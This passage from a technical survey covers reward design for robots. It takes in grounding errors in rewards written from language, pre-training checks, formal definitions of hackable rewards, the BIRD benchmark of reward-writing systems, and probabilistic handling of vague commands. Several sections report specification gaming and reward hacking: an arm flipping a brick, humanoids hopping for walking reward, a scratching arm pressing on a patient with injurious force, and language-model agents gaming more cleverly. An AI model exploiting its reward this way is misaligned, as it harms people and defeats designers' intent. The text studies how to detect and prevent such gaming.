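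The researchers turned this problem into a maze with a pink goal and a yellow goal. The maze contains blocks of nine squares that look like obstacles, but some have lighter squares, called notches, that people can walk through. In the accompanying story, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant.

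Suppose Alice prefers pink but sees every block as solid. She walks through three mazes. In the first, she can reach the pink goal without a notch, so she goes there. In the other two she can't, so she goes to the yellow goal. An observer who assumes she knows about the notches sees her choose yellow twice and pink once.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning infers only the reward R. Rane and colleagues also infer T̃, the person's own picture of how the maze works:

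P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that people who think they can reach both goals go to the one they prefer 90% of the time, and that the four combinations below are equally likely at the start.

| Preferred goal | Knows about notches | Probability of going to pink, yellow, yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Pink | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
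| Yellow | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Pink | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Yellow | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

Using only the top two rows, the machine gives yellow a probability of 0.081 / 0.090, or 90%. Using all four rows, it gives pink a probability of 0.909 / 1.090, or about 83%. Its conclusion about Alice's values changes without any new observations because the added rows include a better explanation for the two trips to yellow.

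The researchers' own models behaved the same way. In this scenario, the model that inferred only the reward was confident but wrong, while the joint model was right. The researchers then showed the paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. For this scenario, 70% answered correctly, compared with at least 98% for the other three. People can evidently make this kind of inference, but many failed to even after being told that walkers might not notice the notches.

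Rane and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much performance a machine can lose by ignoring such differences. The limit is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the limit 110 times larger, so small misunderstandings can greatly reduce performance in tasks with long-term consequences. This is the worst case, and most mistakes would reduce performance less.

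The researchers had specified for the joint model which concept Alice might lack, whereas a household robot would have to consider far more possibilities. The robot can also be the one that lacks a concept, as when the robot with no feature for the laptop concluded that the person liked to have hot coffee nearby. Such a robot can't find the right explanation by reconsidering what the person knows, because it can't represent the laptop's importance.

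### Checks that need no training

Finding a wrong sign in a reward function by training an agent takes a lot of compute. Several checks can examine the function before training, but each misses some errors.

The simplest check is to run the code. The Gran Turismo system tries each reward function on randomly chosen states and actions, which finds crashes but none of the errors in the opening table. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), which generates rewards for the game Minecraft, adds a second language model that checks whether the code matches the first model's description of it. This check might catch a term that is described as a penalty but has a positive sign. But it can miss a mistake about which object the speaker meant, as can the tests that GPT-3.5 wrote for its own code.

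An engineer can also score a few hand-made states whose correct order is obvious, such as the dial at 0, 90 and 180 degrees. The faulty code gives these −90, −88.4 and −86.9, so the dial that has turned too far gets the highest score. The faulty door code gives "ajar" and "shut" the same reward, which exposes the faulty threshold.

Scoring single states can't show that a reward is given too often. A reward of 0.01 for holding the key looks harmless in one state, but it adds up over hundreds of steps. Scoring single states also can't show that the reward function leaves out "gently", because a glass on the table looks the same whether the robot placed it or dropped it.

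Two systems for training other kinds of AI agent test rewards on whole attempts or outputs. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), which creates practice apps for agents that operate software, requires a scripted correct run to trigger the reward before training begins. This catches a reward that no agent can earn, but not one that an agent can also earn by doing the wrong thing. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing programs that grade maths answers, code and tool calls by giving them many wrong outputs and checking which ones they accept. A robot's reward function would need both kinds of test.

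Comparing a reward function's scores for complete trajectories can reveal bad trade-offs. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine published reward functions for which both scores could be calculated, seven gave the crash a higher score.

It's easy to write a reward function that accidentally ranks crashing above staying parked. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 100-kilometre trip and loses 10 for a crash. Crashing halfway scores 40, while staying parked scores 0. Raising the penalty to 100 fixes the order, because the crash then scores −50. But a car that completes one trip in three and crashes halfway on the others still averages 0, the same as a parked car. Knox and colleagues used this kind of calculation on nine reward functions to find the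 crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

With many comparisons, an engineer can calculate a single score. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), measures how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. Without ties, it is

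(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / total pairs

The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. A reward that agrees with the person on eight of ten pairs scores 0.6. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives a version that allows for ties and has the same range.

CARD uses a similar test to avoid unnecessary training. It trains an agent on the first draft and keeps the successful and failed trajectories. When the language model revises the code, CARD recalculates the rewards for these trajectories and trains a new agent only if the successes generally score higher than the failures. Otherwise, it gives the model examples and reports how often the successes scored higher. In a door-unlocking task, the model responded by adding a large reward for success, and the next policy succeeded far more often.

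However, CARD compares the average reward per step instead of the total. Sun and colleagues chose the average because successful attempts usually end sooner, which gives failed ones more time to accumulate reward. The agent in training can use that extra time too. Take a reward that pays 0.02 per step forward and 1 for finishing, and ignore discounting:

| Trajectory | Steps forward | Total reward | Average per step |
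|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 20 | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| Walks in circles | 500 | 10 | 0.02 |

If these were the stored trajectories, the reward would pass CARD's test, even though an agent maximising total reward would walk in circles. Comparing total rewards as well would expose the problem.

Ranking tests also need enough data. In the Gran Turismo experiments, with fewer than about 100 comparisons, the coefficient was only slightly better than chance at predicting which of two rewards would produce the better driver. The system collected ten comparisons per round for at most four rounds, so the researchers concluded that this filter had probably contributed little.

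EARS, a system by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, learns rewards without collecting trajectories. Language models first propose a short list of features, such as the number of critically ill patients and the severity of a lockdown. EARS then makes up pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, asks which is better, and fits the weights to the answers. The resulting rewards matched the true ones better than rewards that a language model wrote directly. But the comparisons contain only feature values, so they can't reveal that the code for a feature measures the wrong thing or that the list is missing a feature.

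Comparing real trajectories can reveal a missing feature if someone chooses the right pair. To find that a reward has no feature for "gently", an engineer could compare two attempts that both put the glass on the table, one softly and one with a bang. The faulty reward would give them the same score. CARD wouldn't make this comparison because it would label both attempts as successes.

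## How optimisation turns a grounding error into specification gaming

A robot that copied a careful person's movements would earn the full reward for putting down the glass, and nobody would notice that "gently" was missing from the formula. A robot that learns by trial and error can also try movements a careful person wouldn't make. If banging the glass down earns the reward a moment sooner, training will favour it.

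Specification gaming usually starts when the designer chooses a feature that matches the intended one in every behaviour the designer has in mind. The optimiser, meaning the training or planning procedure that looks for high reward, also tries behaviours the designer never considered, and in some of them the two features don't match. The machine may settle on one of these behaviours if it gets as much reward as the intended behaviour with less effort, or if training reaches it first.

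### The upside-down brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. While they were designing the reward, the arm learned to turn the brick over instead. Krakovna and colleagues describe the case with a simple reward, the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm isn't touching the brick. The intended outcome was the red brick on top of the blue one, but turning the red brick over also raised its bottom face.

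Suppose both bricks have height h, and ignore the studs.

| What the arm does with the red brick | Height of bottom face | Height of centre | Intended outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 0 | h/2 | No |
| Slides it along the table | 0 | h/2 | No |
| Stacks it on the blue brick | h | 3h/2 | Yes |
| Turns it upside down on the table | h | h/2 | No |
| Puts it upside down on the blue brick | 2h | 3h/2 | No |

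A designer would probably picture the top three rows, where the height of the bottom face correctly shows whether the brick is stacked. Turning the brick over on the table also raises that face to h, and it is quicker because the two bricks don't have to be lined up. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. If the arm needs one second to turn the brick over and four to stack it, and the reward is h at every later step, turning it over gives a total reward of 130h and stacking it gives 70h.

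Under this reward, the best result would be the bottom row, at 2h per step. When a reader asked why the arm hadn't done that, Krakovna and colleagues corrected the account. The arm had received a fixed reward for grasping whenever the brick's bottom face was more than 3 centimetres up, so raising it further earned nothing more. So the word with the faulty grounding was "grasp", not "stack". Popov and colleagues likewise say that the code calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick.

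The researchers had added this reward because the arm almost never stacked the bricks by chance. In the published version, the reward is 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. The paper defines a grasp as the brick being at least 3 centimetres above the table, and says this is possible only if the arm is holding it. That is true if the height is measured at the brick's centre and the brick measures less than 6 centimetres in every direction. But if the height is measured at the bottom face, the arm can meet the definition by flipping over a brick more than 3 centimetres tall.

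With these amounts and the same made-up timings, turning the brick over would earn 0.25 × 130 = 32.5, while stacking it would earn at least 70. If the amounts were the same when the arm learned to turn the brick over, that behaviour wasn't the one that earned the most under the written reward. It was only much easier to find. Suppose random movement turns the brick over once in 100 attempts and stacks it once in 10,000. A thousand attempts will include about ten flips, and there is a 90% chance that they will include no stacks. Training then reinforces the flips, and the arm tries fewer alternatives.

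Popov and colleagues also found that the arm sometimes failed to let go of the brick, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

To rule out the flip, Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick. The published test for stacking instead checks whether a point near the centre of one brick is inside a small box above the other. A brick lying on the table fails this test whichever way up it is. But the test doesn't check orientation, so an upside-down brick in the right place could still pass if the box were large enough.

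### A definition of hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether a written reward could mislead an optimiser. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

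The written and intended rewards are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the written reward while lowering the intended one. If no pair of policies allows this, the rewards are unhackable. A switch that leaves either reward unchanged doesn't count.

In the simplified brick example, stacking the brick and turning it over both earn h. A clumsy policy that stacks the brick half the time and otherwise leaves it on the table earns h/2 on average. The written reward therefore ranks this policy below always turning the brick over, which reverses the intended ranking. An arm that is still learning to stack will usually pass through clumsy policies like this.

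The paper's main theorem is that almost no pairs of rewards are unhackable when the machine can choose from a wide range of policies. A pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value, which makes that reward useless for training.

The theorem assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that there are at least two actions, that the machine can reach every state, and that the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action. The set of policies must also contain an "open set", which roughly means that it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that one's. The set of all policies meets this condition. The set of policies that get close to the maximum written reward also meets it, so considering only well-trained policies doesn't avoid the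 problem.

There is a short proof for policies that can remember what happened earlier:

1. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and another is worst under both.
2. The machine can toss a weighted coin at the start, following the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the value of this mixture rises from the minimum to the maximum under both rewards.
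3. Any other policy therefore has the same value as some mixture under each reward. Suppose the matching λ is 0.6 under one reward and 0.4 under the other. The mixture with λ = 0.5 is then worse than that policy under the first reward and better under the second, which is a reversal.
4. So the two values of λ must be equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

The proof for policies that don't remember the past is harder, but it also relies on total reward being a weighted sum. To illustrate with the mug example, suppose the person cares equally about clearance from the laptop and from themselves, but the written reward gives clearance from the person a weight of 0.9 instead of 1. A path that goes 9.5 centimetres farther from the laptop and 10 centimetres closer to the person raises the written reward by 0.5 and lowers the intended reward by 0.5. If the robot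 can vary its path freely, a trade-off like this is always available unless the written weights are in exactly the same proportion as the intended ones.

With a finite list of policies, there is a non-constant reward that differs from the original and is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition, that the policies' visits to states and actions must not all lie along a single line. But *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a summary by Skalse, says this reward is unlikely to help in practice because it is only a very slight change to the original.

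Even a correct reward can lead to bad behaviour if the robot trains in an inaccurate simulator. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this kind of failure as hackability is defined, but with two world models instead of two rewards, and proves that it is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies.

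Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is very strict. It counts the half-centimetre exchange in the mug example as well as a broken laptop. It also counts reversals that no optimiser would look for. A robot that solved climate change while learning to wash dishes would score badly on a dishwashing reward, but that possible policy is no reason to worry about the reward. A hackable reward also doesn't always lead to hacking.

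*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that is more useful to engineers. It starts from a reference policy under which the written and intended rewards are correlated. In the version in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the written reward is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy on the intended reward. If the reference policy stacks the brick half the time, a reward that makes the arm turn the brick over every time instead of stacking it is hackable. A reward with a slightly wrong weight usually wouldn't be.

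### When a grounding error is harmless

Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show which omissions matter. The robot can clean any combination of three rooms and earns a separate reward for each room it cleans.

| Intended reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Written reward | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | The attic alone beats the bedroom and kitchen together |
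| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | The attic and bedroom together beat the kitchen alone |

Leaving out the kitchen causes no reversal in the top row because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms. The robot will still leave the kitchen dirty if cleaning it takes any effort, so an unhackable reward can have disappointing results. The exception disappears if the robot can act at random. Switching from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, half the time, raises the written reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the intended reward from 1 to 0.5.

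A grounding error is harmless in practice if the optimised behaviour is still good enough by the intended reward. This can happen because nothing in the scene separates the two features, as when the phone lay beside the laptop in FLEX's experiment and avoiding one meant avoiding both. It can also happen because the robot can't perform the behaviour that would exploit the error. If the gripper couldn't rotate, the height of the bottom face would be a good reward for stacking bricks.

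Both kinds of safety depend on things outside the reward function. If somebody moves the phone or fits a better gripper, the same code starts to produce different behaviour. Harmless errors are therefore hard to find, because a robot with the wrong grounding can behave exactly like one with the right grounding for months.

### Stronger optimisers

A better optimiser can also remove the protection. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) were among the first to test this systematically, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents of different capacities on them, and measured how well the agents scored on the intended rewards.

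Their faults came in three types, which overlap with the four decisions from the mug example. Misweighting means that the reward includes the right quantities but weights them wrongly, for instance by giving smooth acceleration too much or too little weight relative to short journeys. An ontological error means that the reward uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, which is close to a grounding error in the narrow sense. A scope error means that the reward measures the right quantity over too small an area. In one traffic task, for example, the written reward measured the cars' speed only near the merge.

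In five of the nine cases, training on the written reward lowered the intended one. Four of these cases included what Pan and colleagues call a phase transition, a sudden change in behaviour as the agent's capacity increased. More capable agents often scored higher on the written reward and lower on the intended one than weaker agents did. An engineer who tested only the weaker agents could have concluded that the reward was sound.

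More optimisation can also reduce specification gaming. Under the published brick rewards, a stronger optimiser would probably have stopped turning the brick over, because stacking it earns more reward. More optimisation helps when an agent is stuck on an easy behaviour that scores fairly well, but does harm when the wrong behaviour earns the highest written reward. For example, more training won't fix an agent that walks in circles to collect a reward for every step. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) finds that among today's language-model agents, more capable models game in more sophisticated ways, but the evidence is mixed on whether they do it more often.

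*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves a related result for cases where a single setting controls how strongly a system optimises. Under broad conditions, the true reward can change direction at most once as the setting increases. If it rises to a peak and then falls, for example, it can't rise again. An engineer could therefore stop at the peak, but finding it requires some measurement of the true reward, and the engineer is using a proxy because that measurement is hard to get.

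### Six systems under the same conditions

Systems that write reward code add another optimiser. A robot searches for behaviour that scores well on a reward function, while a program like Eureka searches for reward functions whose policies score well on a benchmark. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) presents BIRD, a benchmark that runs these systems under matched conditions. BIRD includes versions of 14 published methods, and the paper compares six of them.

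| System | How it searches | What ranks the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the best draft from each round | Reference reward |
| REvolve | Keeps several separate groups of drafts and changes or combines the better ones | Reference reward |
| R* | Also moves parts of one reward function into another and refits the numbers | Reference reward |
| RF-Agent | Explores a branching tree of revisions | Reference reward |
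| CARD | Revises one draft at a time | Nothing |
| RDA | Revises the best draft and the list of subtasks | A model's rating of images |

The reference reward is the human-written one that came with the simulator, and its code is never shown to the language model that writes the drafts. On Meta-World, a collection of tabletop tasks for a robot arm, the ranking used the simulator's own success test instead of the reference reward.

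The comparison covered 21 tasks. Ten came from Meta-World, and five, with simple simulated bodies, came from Gym MuJoCo. In the four from Assistax, an arm helps a patient, and in the two from HumanoidBench, a humanoid walks or crawls. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. Each search trained 40 policies, except CARD's, which trained four.

REvolve did best on every collection except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. None of the other systems consistently beat the rest. The researchers then switched 30 individual design choices on and off in Eureka, RDA and CARD, using nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

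- evaluating each policy at the point in training when it earned the most under its own reward
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- ranking drafts by whether the policy completed the task
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt

The choices with no clear benefit included tips on writing rewards, a list of subtasks in the prompt and repeated ratings by the judging model. Many of these choices came from papers that reported improvements, so those gains may depend on the task or on the rest of the system.

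The researchers also built their own system by making small changes to RDA and testing 24 versions on four Meta-World tasks. The final version, ERA-U, scored 0.21 higher than RDA on those tasks, on a 0-to-1 scale. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks drafts by the reference reward. Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, and excluding the tasks used in development did not change the order.

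Some of the 24 versions checked before training whether each draft gave an expert demonstration more reward than random behaviour. This check, which resembles CARD's test, rejected none of about 600 drafts. Opus 5 apparently makes few errors large enough to fail such a test, at least on these tasks. The test provides little evidence about gaming, because neither the expert demonstration nor the random behaviour came from a search for loopholes.

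Another measurement suggests that these searches don't work by recovering the reference reward. The researchers used EPIC to measure how far the rewards from four systems were from the reference on the ten Meta-World tasks. EPIC distance is 0 when two rewards lead to the same best policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of system and task and rose significantly in ten. A smaller distance also didn't predict a better score. The searches found rewards that trained better policies, and those rewards could differ from the reference in many ways.

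### What people saw in the videos

Two of the researchers watched 257 clips of the trained policies to find out whether high scores meant good behaviour. They rated whether each robot completed its task and, except on Gym MuJoCo, how natural its behaviour looked, meaning how well it matched the way they expected the robot to do the task. The table compares the completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A rank correlation of 1 means the ratings and scores put the clips in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

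| Tasks | Clips | Average score | Average rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two low correlations probably have different causes. On Assistax, the ratings were higher than the scores. The arm often reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was too far away to show whether the tool touched the right place, so some of the error was likely in the ratings. On HumanoidBench, the scores were higher than the ratings, because the robots earned reward for upright forward movement that the raters didn't consider walking. The estimates are also imprecise, and the plausible range for Assistax is 0.00 to 0.76.

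Of the 67 HumanoidBench policies, nine earned at least 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Some of these robots flailed. Strange movement might have been a side effect of training, so the researchers tested the reward directly with two hand-written policies. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained policies. This is good evidence that the fault is in the reference reward. For walking, it multiplies terms for an upright posture, a speed close to one metre per second and low effort, none of which requires the robot to take steps.

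A policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well on its reference reward, although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but they evidently didn't prevent this. Someone who asks a robot to scratch an itch is unlikely to add that it shouldn't press hard enough to injure them.

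Both raters were authors of the paper. They didn't know which system had produced each clip, but they knew what the study was for. On clips that both rated, their scores correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness, so "natural" is a rather vague standard. The HumanoidBench result is less open to dispute, since 70 of its 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

All the clips in the study came from policies trained on model-written rewards, so the study can't show that these rewards are worse than human-written ones. People wrote the reference rewards that the policies exploited.

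### Errors that the score shares

A search over reward functions can correct many mistakes in a draft. If a draft has the wrong sign, its policy will do badly on the score and the search will discard it. But this works only if the score is right about the point in question. BIRD's researchers state the search problem as finding

R* = the reward function R with the highest average F(A(R))

where A(R) is the policy that results from training on R, and F is the score given to that policy. The instruction doesn't appear anywhere in this formula. It influences which drafts the language model writes, but F alone decides which of them survive.

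Suppose F measures forward speed and the instruction is "walk". One draft leads to a backwards hop that scores 0.80. Another has a better grounding for "walk", with terms for alternating steps, and leads to a slower but recognisable walk that scores 0.72. The search keeps the hop and discards the draft with the better grounding. Writing more drafts won't help, because a larger search is more likely to find an even faster hop.

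A search that ranked policies by speed would also have rejected the slightly slower running gait that most people preferred in Eureka's experiment.

Replacing the score with a model that watches videos changes which errors the search can't find. On poor policies, BIRD's judging model agreed with the benchmark score about as well as people did, but on high-scoring policies its average error nearly doubled, to about 0.42. This comparison treats the benchmark score as correct, although it was often wrong on HumanoidBench. The model also rated some clips in which the camera didn't show the relevant part of the scene, while people noticed the problem and rendered the clips again. BIRD recommends giving such models any measurements they need, such as speed, and checking whether they can see the relevant outcome.

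To find an error that the score shares, an engineer needs evidence that the search didn't use. For the scratching policy, that evidence was a poor score from a separate Assistax reward for human preferences. For the humanoids, it came from two people watching videos. An engineer could also avoid treating any written reward as final. In inverse reward design, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes briefly, the machine uses the written reward as a clue to the intended one.

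## Representing doubt about what a word refers to

Most of the systems described so far commit to one reading of a command before the robot moves. FLEX, for example, prompts GPT-4o for the most likely object when a correction could refer to several. If the guess is wrong, the reward function contains no record of the alternatives. A robot can instead keep several candidate reward functions and give each one a probability. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) showed how to calculate these probabilities, known together as a posterior, by combining prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions. The same idea works when the evidence is a sentence.

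### A mixture of readings

For a spoken command, the calculation has two stages:

P(R | u) = Σ P(g | u) × P(R | g, u)

Here u is the utterance, R is a reward function and g is a reading (one candidate grounding of the words). The sum runs over all readings. The first factor is the probability that the speaker meant g. The second is the probability of R given g, and it covers whatever the reading leaves open, such as the threshold.

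In the scene with the mug, a robot told to "Stay well away" might give "laptop" a probability of 0.6 and "person" 0.4, and consider two thresholds for "well away".

| Reading | Threshold | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0.3 m | 0.6 × 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Laptop | 0.5 m | 0.6 × 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Person | 0.3 m | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Person | 0.5 m | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 |

If the person then says "the laptop", the two "person" rows drop out, but the robot still doesn't know how far is enough. If the robot learns instead that 30 centimetres is too close, the two 0.3-metre rows drop out. That settles the threshold but raises the probability of "laptop" only from 0.60 to 0.69.

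Doubt about weights needs another kind of evidence. To find out how much the laptop matters compared with the person, the robot has to see a choice in which protecting one means going nearer the other. With only a single figure such as "60% confident", the robot wouldn't know which kind of doubt it had or what to find out. Robotics research rarely separates these kinds of doubt. Sun and colleagues know of only one earlier study of service robots that treats ambiguity, vagueness and uncertainty separately. They add that KnowNo, a well-known system that generates several candidate actions, handles ambiguity but not vagueness.

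The readings in the table exclude one another, so "both the laptop and the person" would need its own rows. Masked IRL keeps alternatives more simply. When an instruction could be clarified in several ways, Hwang and colleagues prompt GPT-5 to list all the clarifications, and each becomes a separate training example. The list has no probabilities, so a far-fetched clarification counts as much as an obvious one.

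### Choosing a path under doubt

Now go back to the plain "Stay away", with clearance in metres as the reward and the same probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Path | Reward if "laptop" | Reward if "person" | Expected reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

The expected reward is the average of the two rewards, weighted by the probabilities. For D it is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.41.

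A robot that acts on the most likely reading takes A. One that maximises expected reward takes D, which trades five centimetres of distance from the laptop for ten from the person. One that maximises worst-case reward takes C. All three robots have the same probabilities and reward functions, so the posterior alone doesn't determine what to do.

The difference between A and D is tiny here, and D has the highest expected reward only while the probability of "laptop" is between about 0.47 and 0.67. Expected reward is the standard choice, but it relies on the rewards accurately reflecting how good or bad each outcome is. If a mug ten centimetres from the laptop is a disaster rather than just one-sixth as good as one at 60 centimetres, the table understates the risk and C looks more sensible.

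The robot could also ask, "Away from which?" A reliable answer would tell it whether to take A or B, and it would get 0.60 either way. The answer is therefore worth up to 0.60 − 0.41 = 0.19, so the robot should ask only if the delay or annoyance would reduce the reward by no more than that. If the robot were already 95% sure that the person meant the laptop, path A would have an expected reward of 0.575, and the same answer would be worth only 0.025.

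### When the average weights are enough

For a linear reward, a robot that only maximises expected reward can throw away nearly all of its posterior. The proof is short:

1. With weights w, a path τ scores w·φ(τ), where φ(τ) is its list of feature values.
2. The expected reward is the sum of P(w) × (w·φ(τ)) over all the candidate weights.
3. The feature values are the same whichever weights are right, so φ(τ) comes outside the sum. This leaves w̄·φ(τ), where w̄ is the average of the candidate weights.

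The ranking of paths therefore depends only on w̄. The same argument applies to a policy with uncertain results, with the average feature values replacing φ(τ). *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version, adapted from Ramachandran and Amir, in which the robot maximises the average of the candidate reward functions.

In the mug example, the weights are (1, 0) with probability 0.6 and (0, 1) with probability 0.4, so the average is (0.6, 0.4). A second robot that was certain the person cares about both objects, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, would always choose the same path as the first. This is also why C never has the highest expected reward, whatever the probabilities, since no pair of positive weights makes it the best path.

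Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot maximising expected reward ignores the uncertainty it has calculated. Its choice depends only on the mean of the posterior over reward functions, and the rest of the posterior matters only if the robot can use it in some other way.

Asking is one such thing. Both robots would take D without asking, but an answer is worth 0.19 to the doubtful robot and nothing to the certain one. Acting cautiously is another. A cautious robot that is in doubt chooses C, the option with the best worst case, while the certain robot has only one case to consider and stays with D.

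The posterior also matters if the robot may learn more on the way. Suppose all four paths can begin with the same stretch, but the delay from using it reduces the reward by 0.05. If the person names the object before the paths split with probability q, taking the shared stretch has an expected reward of 0.60q + 0.41(1 − q) − 0.05. This is better than going straight to D when q is above about 0.26. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) proves more generally that when an agent will learn its true reward later, its best policy until then balances the average reward against the ability to do well under other possible rewards. The right balance depends on how likely the agent is to learn the true reward at each step.

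### How far is far enough

The unknown threshold of a vague word such as "heavy" can have a probability distribution too. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes an influential model of this kind by Lassiter and Goodman. In this model, a listener who hears that something is heavy infers both how much it probably weighs and where "heavy" probably begins, at the same time.

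In *Explaining vague language*, Égré and Spector (2024) explain how a listener can learn from a vague word without knowing its threshold. The taller Gloria is, the more likely she is to be above the threshold for "tall", so hearing "Gloria is tall" should raise the listener's estimate of her height. A robot can use the same relationship when it chooses a distance. It knows the distance but not the threshold, so it needs the probability that a given distance is enough.

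Let "away from the laptop" mean "farther than t", with t equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 metres. For a distance d in that range,

P(d is enough) = P(t < d) = (d − 0.2) / 0.4

At 0.3 metres this is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, so there is one chance in four that 30 centimetres is enough. (A uniform distribution is a common starting point. *The Language of Generalization* (2016) uses one for the share of a category that must have a property before a general statement about the category counts as true.)

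If the reward is 1 when a path is far enough away and 0 otherwise, this probability is also the expected reward. When the robot knows the person meant the laptop, path A scores 1, D scores 0.875, C scores 0.25 and B scores 0.

The robot has to average the rewards, not the thresholds. The average threshold is 0.4 metres, and with that value A and D both score 1, even though there is a one in eight chance that D is too close. The average-weights shortcut fails here because the reward isn't proportional to the threshold.

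The threshold also changes how the robot should handle the ambiguity. Suppose it is again 60% sure of "laptop", and the same threshold applies to either object. The expected rewards are then 0.60 for A, 0.40 for B, 0.25 for C and 0.525 for D. A now has a higher expected reward than D, because D's extra ten centimetres put the mug only 0.20 metres from the person, which is too close under every threshold the robot considers. Whether the robot should compromise between two readings therefore depends on the form of the reward as well as on the probabilities.

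The two kinds of doubt also interact when the robot asks questions. Asking "Away from which?" raises the expected reward from 0.60 to 1. The answer to "Is 30 centimetres enough?" is yes one time in four. After a yes, a path like C, moved slightly farther out if necessary, satisfies both readings, so the robot doesn't need to know which object the person meant. After a no, A is still the best choice, at 0.60. The expected reward from asking the second question is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.70, an increase of 0.10. That is a smaller gain than the first question gives, but it shows that clarifying a vague word can remove the need to clarify an ambiguous one.

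### Vague words carry information

Replacing a vague word with a fixed range makes it easy to code, but loses the information that some values are more likely than others. Égré and Spector's treatment of "around" shows this with a listener who wants to know how many people came to an event, where the possible answers are 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 80. "Around 40" could mean exactly 40, or from 30 to 50, 20 to 60, 10 to 70 or 0 to 80. The number 40 falls inside all five ranges, 30 and 50 inside four, and 0 and 80 inside only one. If the ranges are equally likely, the listener's probabilities are proportional to these counts, from 0.20 for 40 people down to 0.04 for 0 or 80.

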